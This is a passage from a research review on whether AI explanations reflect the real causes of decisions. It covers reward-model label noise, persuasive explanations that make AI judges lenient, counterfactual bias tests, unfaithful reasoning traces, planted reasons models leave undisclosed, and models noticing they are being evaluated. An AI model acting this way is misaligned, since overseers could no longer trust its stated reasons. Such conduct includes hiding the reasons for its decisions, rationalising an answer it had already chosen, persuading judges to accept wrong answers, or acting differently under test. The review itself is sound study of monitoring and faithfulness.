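where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two scores is called the margin. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic, after swapping the labels of some pairs at random. The average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for a small model with 86 million internal numbers, and when 32.6% were wrong for a model with 2 billion.

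Developers usually check accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels wrong, the small model's accuracy fell by just 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share s of the labels are then swapped. In the resulting data, A wins with probability

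p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

If p is 0.9 and s is 0.2, p′ is 0.74. The margin of a reward model that fits the data perfectly is log(p′ / (1 − p′)), which falls from about 2.2 to 1.05. A still scores higher, so accuracy does not change.

When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Two competent justifications for the same decision are likely to have a small margin, so annotators' mistakes about them could be especially damaging.

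Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels were wrong, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and when half were wrong, which made the labels random, they did not improve at all. Yet even the model trained on random labels gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Its labels contained no information about quality, and it tended to rank answers by length. Developers who watched only its scores would have thought that the picks were getting better.

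### Explanations that make judges lenient

A justification can also mislead a scorer about the decision it supports. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, all models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to make things up. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the accompanying explanations.

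| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points, about as much as arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats. Techniques that produced more obviously persuasive language worked no better than the others.

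#### Leniency and discrimination

Judges may reject fewer wrong answers because they have become more willing to accept any answer, or because they have become worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory separates these effects. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R is the share of right answers rejected, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more leniency. With the averages in the table, a plain justification changes c from −0.46 to −0.84, and d′ from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and got a similar result. Leniency clearly increased on average, while the small change in discrimination could have been chance.

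These figures also suggest that a model could gain by explaining itself to such judges, whether its answer was right or wrong. Without explanations, the judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, a gap of about 19 points. With plain justifications, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%, a gap of about 17. Adding a justification therefore raised acceptance by about 11 points for right answers and 13 for wrong ones. Training on these verdicts would reward plausible explanations while leaving the incentive to be right almost unchanged. If training only compared responses with each other, explaining would stop being an advantage once every response included an explanation, but by then the model would have learned to defend its wrong answers too.

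Generic explanations that never mentioned the question made the judges slightly stricter. Explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter, raising their rejection rate for right answers by 30.7 points. The judges' leniency apparently came from specific support for the answer they were judging.

Some judges resisted persuasive explanations better than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images. Being able to answer a question only partly protected the judges. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. The researchers set the commercial models to reason as little as possible in the main tests, but a separate test found that asking judges to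 reason before their verdict did not remove the effect.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

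#### Making judges collect evidence first

In Cai and colleagues' tests, telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, but the effect varied greatly between models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) instead changed the order in which five small models carried out the steps of judging. The models compared two summaries, one labelled as a language model's work and the other as older software's, though both were usually paraphrases by the same language model. Some judges gave a verdict and then explained it. Others first wrote notes with quotations, then had to base their scores on those notes without changing them.

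When Tapwal and colleagues reversed the labels and later corrected them, judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time if they had given a verdict first, and 5–22% of the time if they had written notes first. This resembles Liu's finding that judges are less biased when they write their reasons before deciding. But without labels, the judges that wrote notes first declared a tie in 82–94% of cases, while those that gave a verdict first almost never did. Some of the apparent resistance to the labels may therefore come from a tendency to call ties. The study also reported no margins of error.

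In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Verdicts moved 4–11 points toward the padded summary when judges decided directly, and 9–14 points when they first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. These criteria may have given the judges better-sounding reasons to prefer the longer text. When judges had to write fixed notes, the shift was at most 2 points.

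### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Many newer reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers often train them by rewarding the right choice, but a guess is right half the time, so a poor critique can easily earn a reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even in leading models. Some of these critiques contained errors, and others mentioned only trivial faults. *R-Align* (2026) calls a correct choice with a flawed critique "spurious correctness".

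Judging the critiques directly is difficult too. On 49 examples with known labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time about whether a critique was sound. Its accuracy rose to 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those in a human critique of the same answers. The sample is small, but two cheaper models improved even more.

#### Adding a reward for the rationale

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of human experts' reasons also appear among a model's reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the expert preferred. The larger model, o3, gave as reasons that the other answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the expert's four points. The reasons o3-mini gave were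 the winner's emoji and layout, which matched none of them.

The researchers then trained reward models with two kinds of reward. One depended only on the verdict. The other was a product,

R = R(rationale) × R(verdict),

so that good reasons earned nothing if the verdict was wrong. The rationale score was higher when the model matched more of the expert's reasons and listed them early. The table shows the average share of human reasons matched.

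| Training | Mixed tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for verdict and rationale | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under that reward, but fell almost to zero under the combined reward. The combined reward also improved verdicts. On JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges, the larger model scored 82.0% with it and 75.7% with the reward for verdicts alone.

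The researchers also tried rewarding only the rationale. The model then gave verdicts that did not fit its own reasons, presumably because nothing in the reward connected the two. The reward improved the stated reasons without making the model base its verdicts on them.

The combined reward may have done better, but the experiment doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the verdicts. The models wrote their reasons first, so the reasons could have influenced the choice. But human reasons also contain more information about what people value than a simple preference does, so learning from them could have improved a judge's verdicts even if its written reasons had no influence. To test whether they did, the researchers would have had to change the written reasons and see whether the verdicts changed too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive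 alignment". That term usually implies hidden aims, but a mismatch with human reasons isn't evidence of them. The human reasons may not be accurate either, since some of Wu's annotators readily explained choices they had never made.

Later work supports rewarding critiques but raises doubts about whether the combined reward is worth the human critiques it requires. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, found that the combined reward did no better on standard tests than a reward for verdicts alone. The comparison was uneven, because the need for human critiques limited the combined reward to 12,000 examples, while the verdict reward had 60,000. Their method learns from those critiques to write a checklist for each new pair, then rewards critiques that cover the checklist's points correctly. Without this reward, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to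 26%.

### What a reader of the text can check

A scorer who has the case file can check whether a justification's facts are true and relevant and whether its argument is consistent. Cai and colleagues' judges noticed irrelevant explanations, and Kim and colleagues' participants responded to inconsistencies. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests these skills by replacing or deleting steps in sound reasoning and asking judges to find the changes. It calls a step "causally" unfaithful if the step doesn't follow from its context, but this tests logic, not what influenced the answer.

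Even careful scorers can misjudge evidence and relevance, and some models assigned to monitor motivated reasoning have accepted it. Better scorers could make fewer of these errors, but they would need evidence from outside the written justification to judge what caused a decision.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could identify causes within a reasoning trace. Eighty people with university degrees read traces that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. For each of 50 questions, they chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

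Levy and colleagues found the influential sentences by deleting earlier ones, one at a time, and running the model again. In one trace, the model wrote that each sprint in a problem was 60 metres. The sentence that influenced this step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the earlier sentence that gave the distance, as a reader might expect. Without it, the model wrote a different kind of sentence next. Such an influence may not matter to the final answer, so readers could still be better at identifying the steps that do.

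## Testing a model by changing what it is given

Nisbett and Wilson found out what influenced shoppers by moving stockings around a table and counting choices. The same approach works much better on a language model. A tester can give the model a thousand loan files, then the same files with one detail changed. If each file arrives in a fresh conversation, the model has no memory of the others, which would be impossible to arrange with a human loan adviser.

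### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test changes one feature of an input, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the feature. A bank that suspects its loan model of using addresses could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the feature, in this case the applicant's address.
2. Make pairs of files that differ only in that feature, with one copy giving an address in a rich district and the other an address in a poor one.
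3. Run every file in a separate conversation, and run some files again unchanged to measure how much the decisions vary by chance.
4. Compare the two decisions in each pair.
5. Where they differ, check whether either explanation gives the address as a factor.

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 pairs (the numbers are invented). In 880 of them, the model makes the same decision on both copies. In 90, it approves the applicant from the rich district and refuses the one from the poor district, and in 30 it does the opposite. In 15 of the 120 pairs with different decisions, at least one explanation gives the address as a factor.

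The net effect is the difference between the two kinds of flip, divided by the number of pairs:

(90 − 30) / 1,000 = 6 percentage points.

In other words, the model approves 6 more applicants in every hundred when they live in the rich district.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the address had no influence, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, so 120 flips should divide into roughly 60 and 60. The test statistic measures how far the actual numbers are from an even split:

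(90 − 30)² / (90 + 30) = 3,600 / 120 = 30.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance, about one time in twenty, and a value of 30 or more about once in 20 million tests. If the flips had split 65 to 55, the statistic would have been only 0.8, and the bank would have no good evidence that the address mattered. The 880 pairs with matching decisions don't enter the calculation because they favour neither direction.

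The acknowledgement rate is 15 / 120 = 12.5%. It covers only the flipped pairs, because in those the address may have changed the decision. Counting all 1,000 pairs would mostly measure how often the model mentions an address that did not matter.

### Running the same file twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may approve a borderline file once and refuse it the next time. Some of the 120 flips would therefore have happened even if the tester had changed nothing.

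Suppose the bank runs 1,000 unaltered files twice and the decision changes in 60 of them. About 60 of the 120 flips in the main test are then probably due to chance, and the address accounts for only the other 60. A truthful explanation of a chance flip would not give the address as the cause. If all 15 acknowledgements came from the 60 pairs where the address mattered, the acknowledgement rate for those pairs would be 25%, twice the original figure.

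Now suppose the decision changes in only 10 of the unaltered files. The address must then have caused nearly all the flips in the main test, including most of the 30 in which the poor address helped. It would be affecting about 11% of the files, but the net effect is only 6 points because the flips in opposite directions partly cancel out.

The net effect and the McNemar statistic are the same in both cases. A tester can skip the reruns if the only question is whether the address shifts approvals overall, but needs them to judge how honest the explanations are. Running each version of a file many times is better still. If the model approves one version nine times in ten and the other six times in ten, the tester has measured an influence on that particular file, which a single pair of decisions can't do.

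### Planted hints and reversed questions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts changed models' answers, but the models' written reasoning left out the bias. Chen and colleagues followed with *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which studied models trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI says both papers inspired its "intervention evaluations", which test whether a monitor reading the trace can tell why an agent's behaviour changed.

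These experiments planted the influence, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked ordinary questions in two opposite forms. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes, but it usually answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable unless you compare it with the other.

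The researchers tested 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair only if the model was far less accurate on one form of the question and the error matched a general leaning toward yes or no. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for eight of the models with low rates, only 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria, which suggests that some of the original flags were due to sampling noise.

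Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean toward an answer and then find reasons for it. They acknowledge that reversing a question may instead change which facts a model recalls, and that the model may then reason honestly from those facts. In that case, the order of the question would still help cause the answer, and the trace would still omit it, but the model would not be rationalizing.

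### An automated search for unmentioned biases

A bank can test whether addresses influence a model's decisions only if somebody thinks to check them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for features to test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using 1,336 to 2,500 files per task. For each task, another language model read 30 files, without seeing any decisions, and proposed features that might sway a biased judge. A second model wrote two versions of each file for every feature, one with more of it and one with less. A third discarded the 42% of proposed features whose edits had also changed something else.

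The search then ran McNemar's test on growing batches of pairs. It dropped any feature that the model cited in more than 30% of either its original responses or the flipped cases. The table lists some of the remaining biases.

| Model and task | Version the model favoured | Net effect | Cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Ethnic minority | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
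| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal language | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |

Preferences for women and for ethnic minorities appeared in all three tasks. In this search, "bias" meant any systematic influence, fair or unfair, and a bank might defend some of these influences. For example, fluent Spanish could be useful in many jobs, though the job in the published example didn't require it.

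One pair of loan files shows how a feature the model doesn't mention can affect its decision. The applicant was a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564 and wanted to buy a motorcycle. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When the file described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. A reviewer who saw only one of these responses would probably find it satisfactory.

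#### How reliable the search is

Testing 100 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false alarms by chance. The researchers therefore divided the threshold by the number of features, so each of 100 features would have to reach 0.05%. The address in the invented example would pass easily, but weaker influences would not. With 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.1%, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4.6 points if a fifth of the pairs flipped. If the search finds nothing, the model may still have many smaller biases.

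The reported margins of error look too wide given the test results. For religion, the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, and the intervals for 17 of the 52 detected biases include zero. The researchers probably used a formula meant for two unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing that makes McNemar's test sensitive.

A more serious gap is that the models gave only one response to each version of a file. Without reruns, we can't tell how many of the flips were due to chance, so the 12.4% figure for religion may be too low in the same way as the invented 12.5%. Chance might also explain why the janitor's two decisions differed, though it almost certainly doesn't explain the bias across 1,490 pairs of files.

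The researchers tested the search on biases they had planted by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features, either secretly or openly. The search detected 85% of the secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all the open ones.

The researchers also compared QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, with an ordinary model from the same family. On the loan task, the search found the same number of unmentioned biases in both, though not the same ones. Learning to reason at length had apparently not made the model's stated reasons more complete.

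### Editing the reasoning trace

A tester can also leave the loan file alone and change the reasoning. If a model decides by working through its trace, damaging the trace should change the decision. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four kinds of damage on a large model that was answering multiple-choice questions:

- cutting the trace off after each sentence and asking for an answer
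- inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there
- rewording the trace, in case the model had hidden information in its phrasing
- replacing the trace with rows of dots, in case the model only needed more room to compute

In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using the text. Because 6% was not one of the answer choices, the model picked 4.67%.

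The table shows how much this varied between tasks. The last column is roughly the average share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the trace at different points.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Broad knowledge exam | 68% | 71% | 12% |
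| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model relied on its trace for algebra, which it did badly without one, but hardly relied on it for easy science. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can evidently follow its written reasoning without benefiting from it. Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy, and the dots did not help at all, so the model seemed to be using the ordinary meaning of the text on these tasks. Larger models relied on the trace less on most tasks.

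### Why relying on the trace is not enough

A decision can depend on a trace that omits its real cause. Suppose the janitor's ethnicity led the model to write that the income looked suspicious, and that this sentence then led it to refuse the loan. Deleting the sentence would change the decision, so the trace would pass every test of dependence without mentioning ethnicity. This is motivated reasoning in Howe and Carroll's sense, and it becomes more effective the more closely a model follows its own text.

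Holding the trace fixed can show whether a feature affects the decision through the written reasoning or independently of it. The bank takes the trace that the model wrote for the applicant in the rich district, inserts it into the file from the poor district, and asks only for the decision. If the refusal becomes an approval, the address was affecting the decision through the trace. If the model still refuses, the address can affect the decision without the trace. Suppose the net effect falls from 6 points to 1 when both copies of the file share the same trace. Most of the address's influence would then have come through reasoning that didn't mention it. The bank should keep the address out of the copied trace, because otherwise it would be changing two things at once.

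A trace may also describe a model's reasons correctly even if the model would have reached the same decision without it, just as the experienced adviser who refuses at a glance may still explain the refusal correctly. Lanham and colleagues make both points, and treat their tests as ways to rule out particular failures, not as proof that a trace is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer from reasoning whose steps have no real connection to the question or the answer.

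There is also some direct evidence that dependence and faithfulness do not always go together. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly kept the same answer with and without a trace on questions where they already leaned strongly toward one answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where they leaned only weakly. If unfaithful reasoning were simply reasoning that the model ignored, it should have been more common on the questions where the trace made little difference. A weak leaning may be enough to shape the reasoning but not enough to settle the answer without it.

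### Planting a reason and asking about it

The explanation a model gives after its answer can also omit a reason that was in its trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, wrote such reasons and inserted them into models' traces. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose each request because one item almost always appeared in the answers. The inserted text was an instruction to leave that item out.

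Some of the inserted reasons were mild, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were absurdly hostile, for example that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. The model continued the trace as if it had written the inserted text itself, then produced its list. The researchers then asked why it had not mentioned Einstein. An answer counted as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

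| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that kept the item | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hostile | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hostile | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hostile | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, more than 99% of the lists contained the expected item, so the traces influenced the answers. But the inserted reason rarely appeared in the explanations that followed, especially when it was hostile. The explanations mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a variety of fields or choosing scientists whose main work fell within the century.

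Some of the low disclosure rates may be misleading. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when a model had dropped the item, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 responses with an inserted reason. If they asked it every time, many models had to explain an omission they hadn't made. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the lists with a mild reason, so counting only the lists that omitted it would raise its disclosure rate from 35.3% to about 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for hostile reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%. The finding about hostile reasons is therefore secure, but the one about mild reasons is much less so.

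The most revealing result is that Qwen3-235B disclosed mild reasons four times as often as hostile ones, even though both kinds of text appeared in the same place and were almost equally effective. Whether a reason was acceptable to repeat apparently affected whether the model repeated it, as with the Chinese judges who followed an earlier ruling but left it out of their judgments. Developers train models not to write hateful things, and that training may explain much of the model's failure to disclose hostile reasons. The experiment can't confirm this because it compared finished models without varying their training.

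When the researchers inserted the text in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user's request. It treated the reason as its own only when the text was inside the trace. The method therefore imitates a model's own reasoning fairly well, though a model would seldom write anything like the hostile examples unprompted.

### Objections to these tests

#### Somebody has to guess the feature

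The automated search reduces this problem, but it can test only the features that a language model proposes. Reversed questions don't require guessing which feature matters, because two contradictory answers are evidence of a fault whatever caused them. A bank could run a similar test by raising the income on applications and changing nothing else. If this turned approvals into refusals more often than chance would explain, something would be wrong with the model's stated use of income, even if nobody knew what. But such checks work only where logic or common sense determines how the two answers should relate.

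#### The edit may change something else

An address gives information about property values, and a new first name may suggest a different age or social class as well as a different sex. In the search for biases, adding grammatical errors to a loan application may have made the applicant seem careless, which a lender could consider relevant.

Testers can reduce this risk by making the same change in several ways. The hiring tests changed pronouns in some files, changed first names in others, and added phrases such as "male Director" in still others. If all the versions move decisions in the same direction, an accident of wording is a less likely explanation. Testers should also make equally small edits that ought not to matter, such as a different house number in the same street, because models sometimes react to trivial changes.

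Edits to a model's own text are harder to disguise. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in the answers of 19 models with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the models were writing. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of the replies became incoherent or repetitive, or dwelt on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been substituted. Comments on the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke by the model or a mistake by the user. This substitution is far cruder than changing 24% to 20%, but it shows that editing a trace can change the answer by disrupting the model, whether or not the deleted content mattered.

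#### A mention may not reveal a feature's weight

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex much more often than the other models in the search. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its original responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions it sometimes treated an applicant's background as an advantage, but in loan decisions it noted such details and called them irrelevant. The search excluded many of these features because it counted even a dismissal as a mention. If a feature that the model called irrelevant had changed the decision, the explanation would have been false, and more misleading than one that omitted the feature.

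Acknowledgement rates can therefore make a model look more honest than it is. A stricter test would check whether an explanation correctly states the direction and size of an influence, as Nisbett and Bellows did with people. For models, Siegel and colleagues have proposed measuring how far an edit shifts the probability of each possible decision, instead of only counting how often the decision changes. An influence that moved the chance of approval from 90% to 60% would then count for more than one that moved it from 51% to 49%.

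#### Silence may be appropriate

An honest letter needs to give only the principal reasons. A feature that moves approvals by 3.7 points makes no difference in most files, so the model is right not to mention it in those letters. Testers therefore look at the flipped pairs, but a flip doesn't prove that the feature was a principal reason. An applicant whose debts are nearly too high may lose the loan because of the address, even though the debts counted far more against the application.

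The bank could settle this by varying both the address and the income. If moving to the rich district helps an applicant as much as an extra $500 of income, omitting the address is a minor fault, but if it helps as much as an extra $20,000, the letter has left out one of the main reasons. The answer may differ between files, so if a model rarely acknowledges a factor with a small net effect, that doesn't by itself show that its explanations are dishonest.

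Another, more practical objection is that overseers may not need complete explanations. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, and that a monitor mainly needs to recognize specific things, such as whether an action will cause harm. By this measure, leading models' traces were generally useful, though not perfectly, and longer traces were usually more useful. The argument is reasonable for someone watching for sabotage, but an applicant refused by a bank wants to know why, and cannot learn that from a trace that would only reveal harmful actions.

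### Models that need less written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that a model had to write out its reasoning to do algebra well. That has become less true. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

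According to a news account of the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

A typical loan decision probably requires less hidden computation than a 40-minute competition problem. If so, such a model could decide the case before writing anything, and its entire trace could be a justification written for the reader. The result shows only that the difficulty of the task no longer prevents this, not that models do it when they are free to write. Trace-editing tests will still show whether a particular decision depended on the text, but testers should expect to find more decisions that did not.

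The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows only that models can omit content when told to, but that ability makes the absence of addresses from a trace weaker evidence that addresses played no part.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models reason better without a trace when the first stage of training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its trace contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects traces to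 become less informative as models improve.

Changing the loan file still works when there is no trace, because the tester needs only the decision and the letter. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats overseeing agents during real use as increasingly important, since developers cannot guarantee how agents will behave. A bank could build its own tests from real loan files, changing one detail in each, because a model may recognize a large set of neat, invented applications as a test.

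## Testing a model by reading its internal activity

A counterfactual test needs a second version of every file. If the bank could see what its model was computing while processing a real application, it might notice the influence of an address without needing that second version. Anyone with access to a model's internal numbers can record everything it computes, but working out what the recordings mean is hard.

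### Activations, probes and steering

A language model turns each token it reads into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each change it slightly. These lists are the model's activations. Unlike the numbers set in training, activations change with the text. By the last word of a loan file, they can reflect anything in the file.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one piece of information in the activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to test whether five fairly small models had settled on an answer before they began to reason:

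1. They gave a model 500 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and let it reason before answering.
2. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began.
3. They averaged the recordings for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, w = μ(yes) − μ(no).
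4. They took 500 new questions and scored each one by how closely its activations lined up with w.

The usual measure of a probe's success is its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
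|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where written reasoning made no real difference to accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where the model apparently worked out much of the answer as it wrote.

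A good prediction doesn't show that the probe has found a cause of the answer. A bank's refusals might be predictable from the thickness of the file, though nobody refuses a loan because of thickness. Steering tests for a cause by changing the activations while the model is running and watching what it writes. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations x at every step:

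x′ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". Any large push might disrupt the computation and change the answer by accident, so the experiment also included pushes of the same size in random directions. These changed up to about half the answers, as expected if a damaged model were guessing between two options. Pushes along the probe's direction changed more answers, and the difference was clearest in the larger models, whose answers mostly stayed the same under random pushes.

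### Arguments for an imposed answer

Steering also affected the reasoning. One model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible, and it correctly said no. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call such invented facts confabulation. In other cases the model stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. With stronger steering, more of the responses had both false facts and bad logic.

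*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, locates the early answer more precisely. In three model families, the activations at the end of each answer option, including at the punctuation mark after it, contained a signal of whether the model treated that option as correct. Researchers call this signal the model's "belief" about an answer. Steering it toward a different option led the model to make up reasoning to support that option. The effect was weaker for multi-step math questions.

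*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a model decides whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. The researchers could predict the decision from the model's activations, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

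These results are stronger than those from choice blindness in one respect, because the experimenters created the cause themselves and so know that the model's argument left it out. But the steering was artificial, and Cox and colleagues kept it on throughout the response, including at the words that gave the answer. In some cases it may therefore have forced the answer directly, with the argument playing no part. In the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length, the probe could still predict answers to some extent, but steering rarely changed them.

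### Detecting a hint that the model does not mention

Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to look for rationalization that arose without steering. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, school science, common sense and algebra. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then again for each option with a hint favoring that option. The hint was either an expert's opinion, an earlier reply in which the model had supposedly given that answer, or a formatting tag that marked the option as correct.

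Comparing the answers with and without the hint sorts the responses into three main groups:

- *Motivated*: the model switched to the hinted answer.
- *Aligned*: the model gave the hinted answer, but had also given it without the hint.
- *Resistant*: the model kept its own answer and ignored the hint.

The supposed earlier reply caused the most switching and the formatting tag the least. Models switched more on common-sense questions than on algebra.

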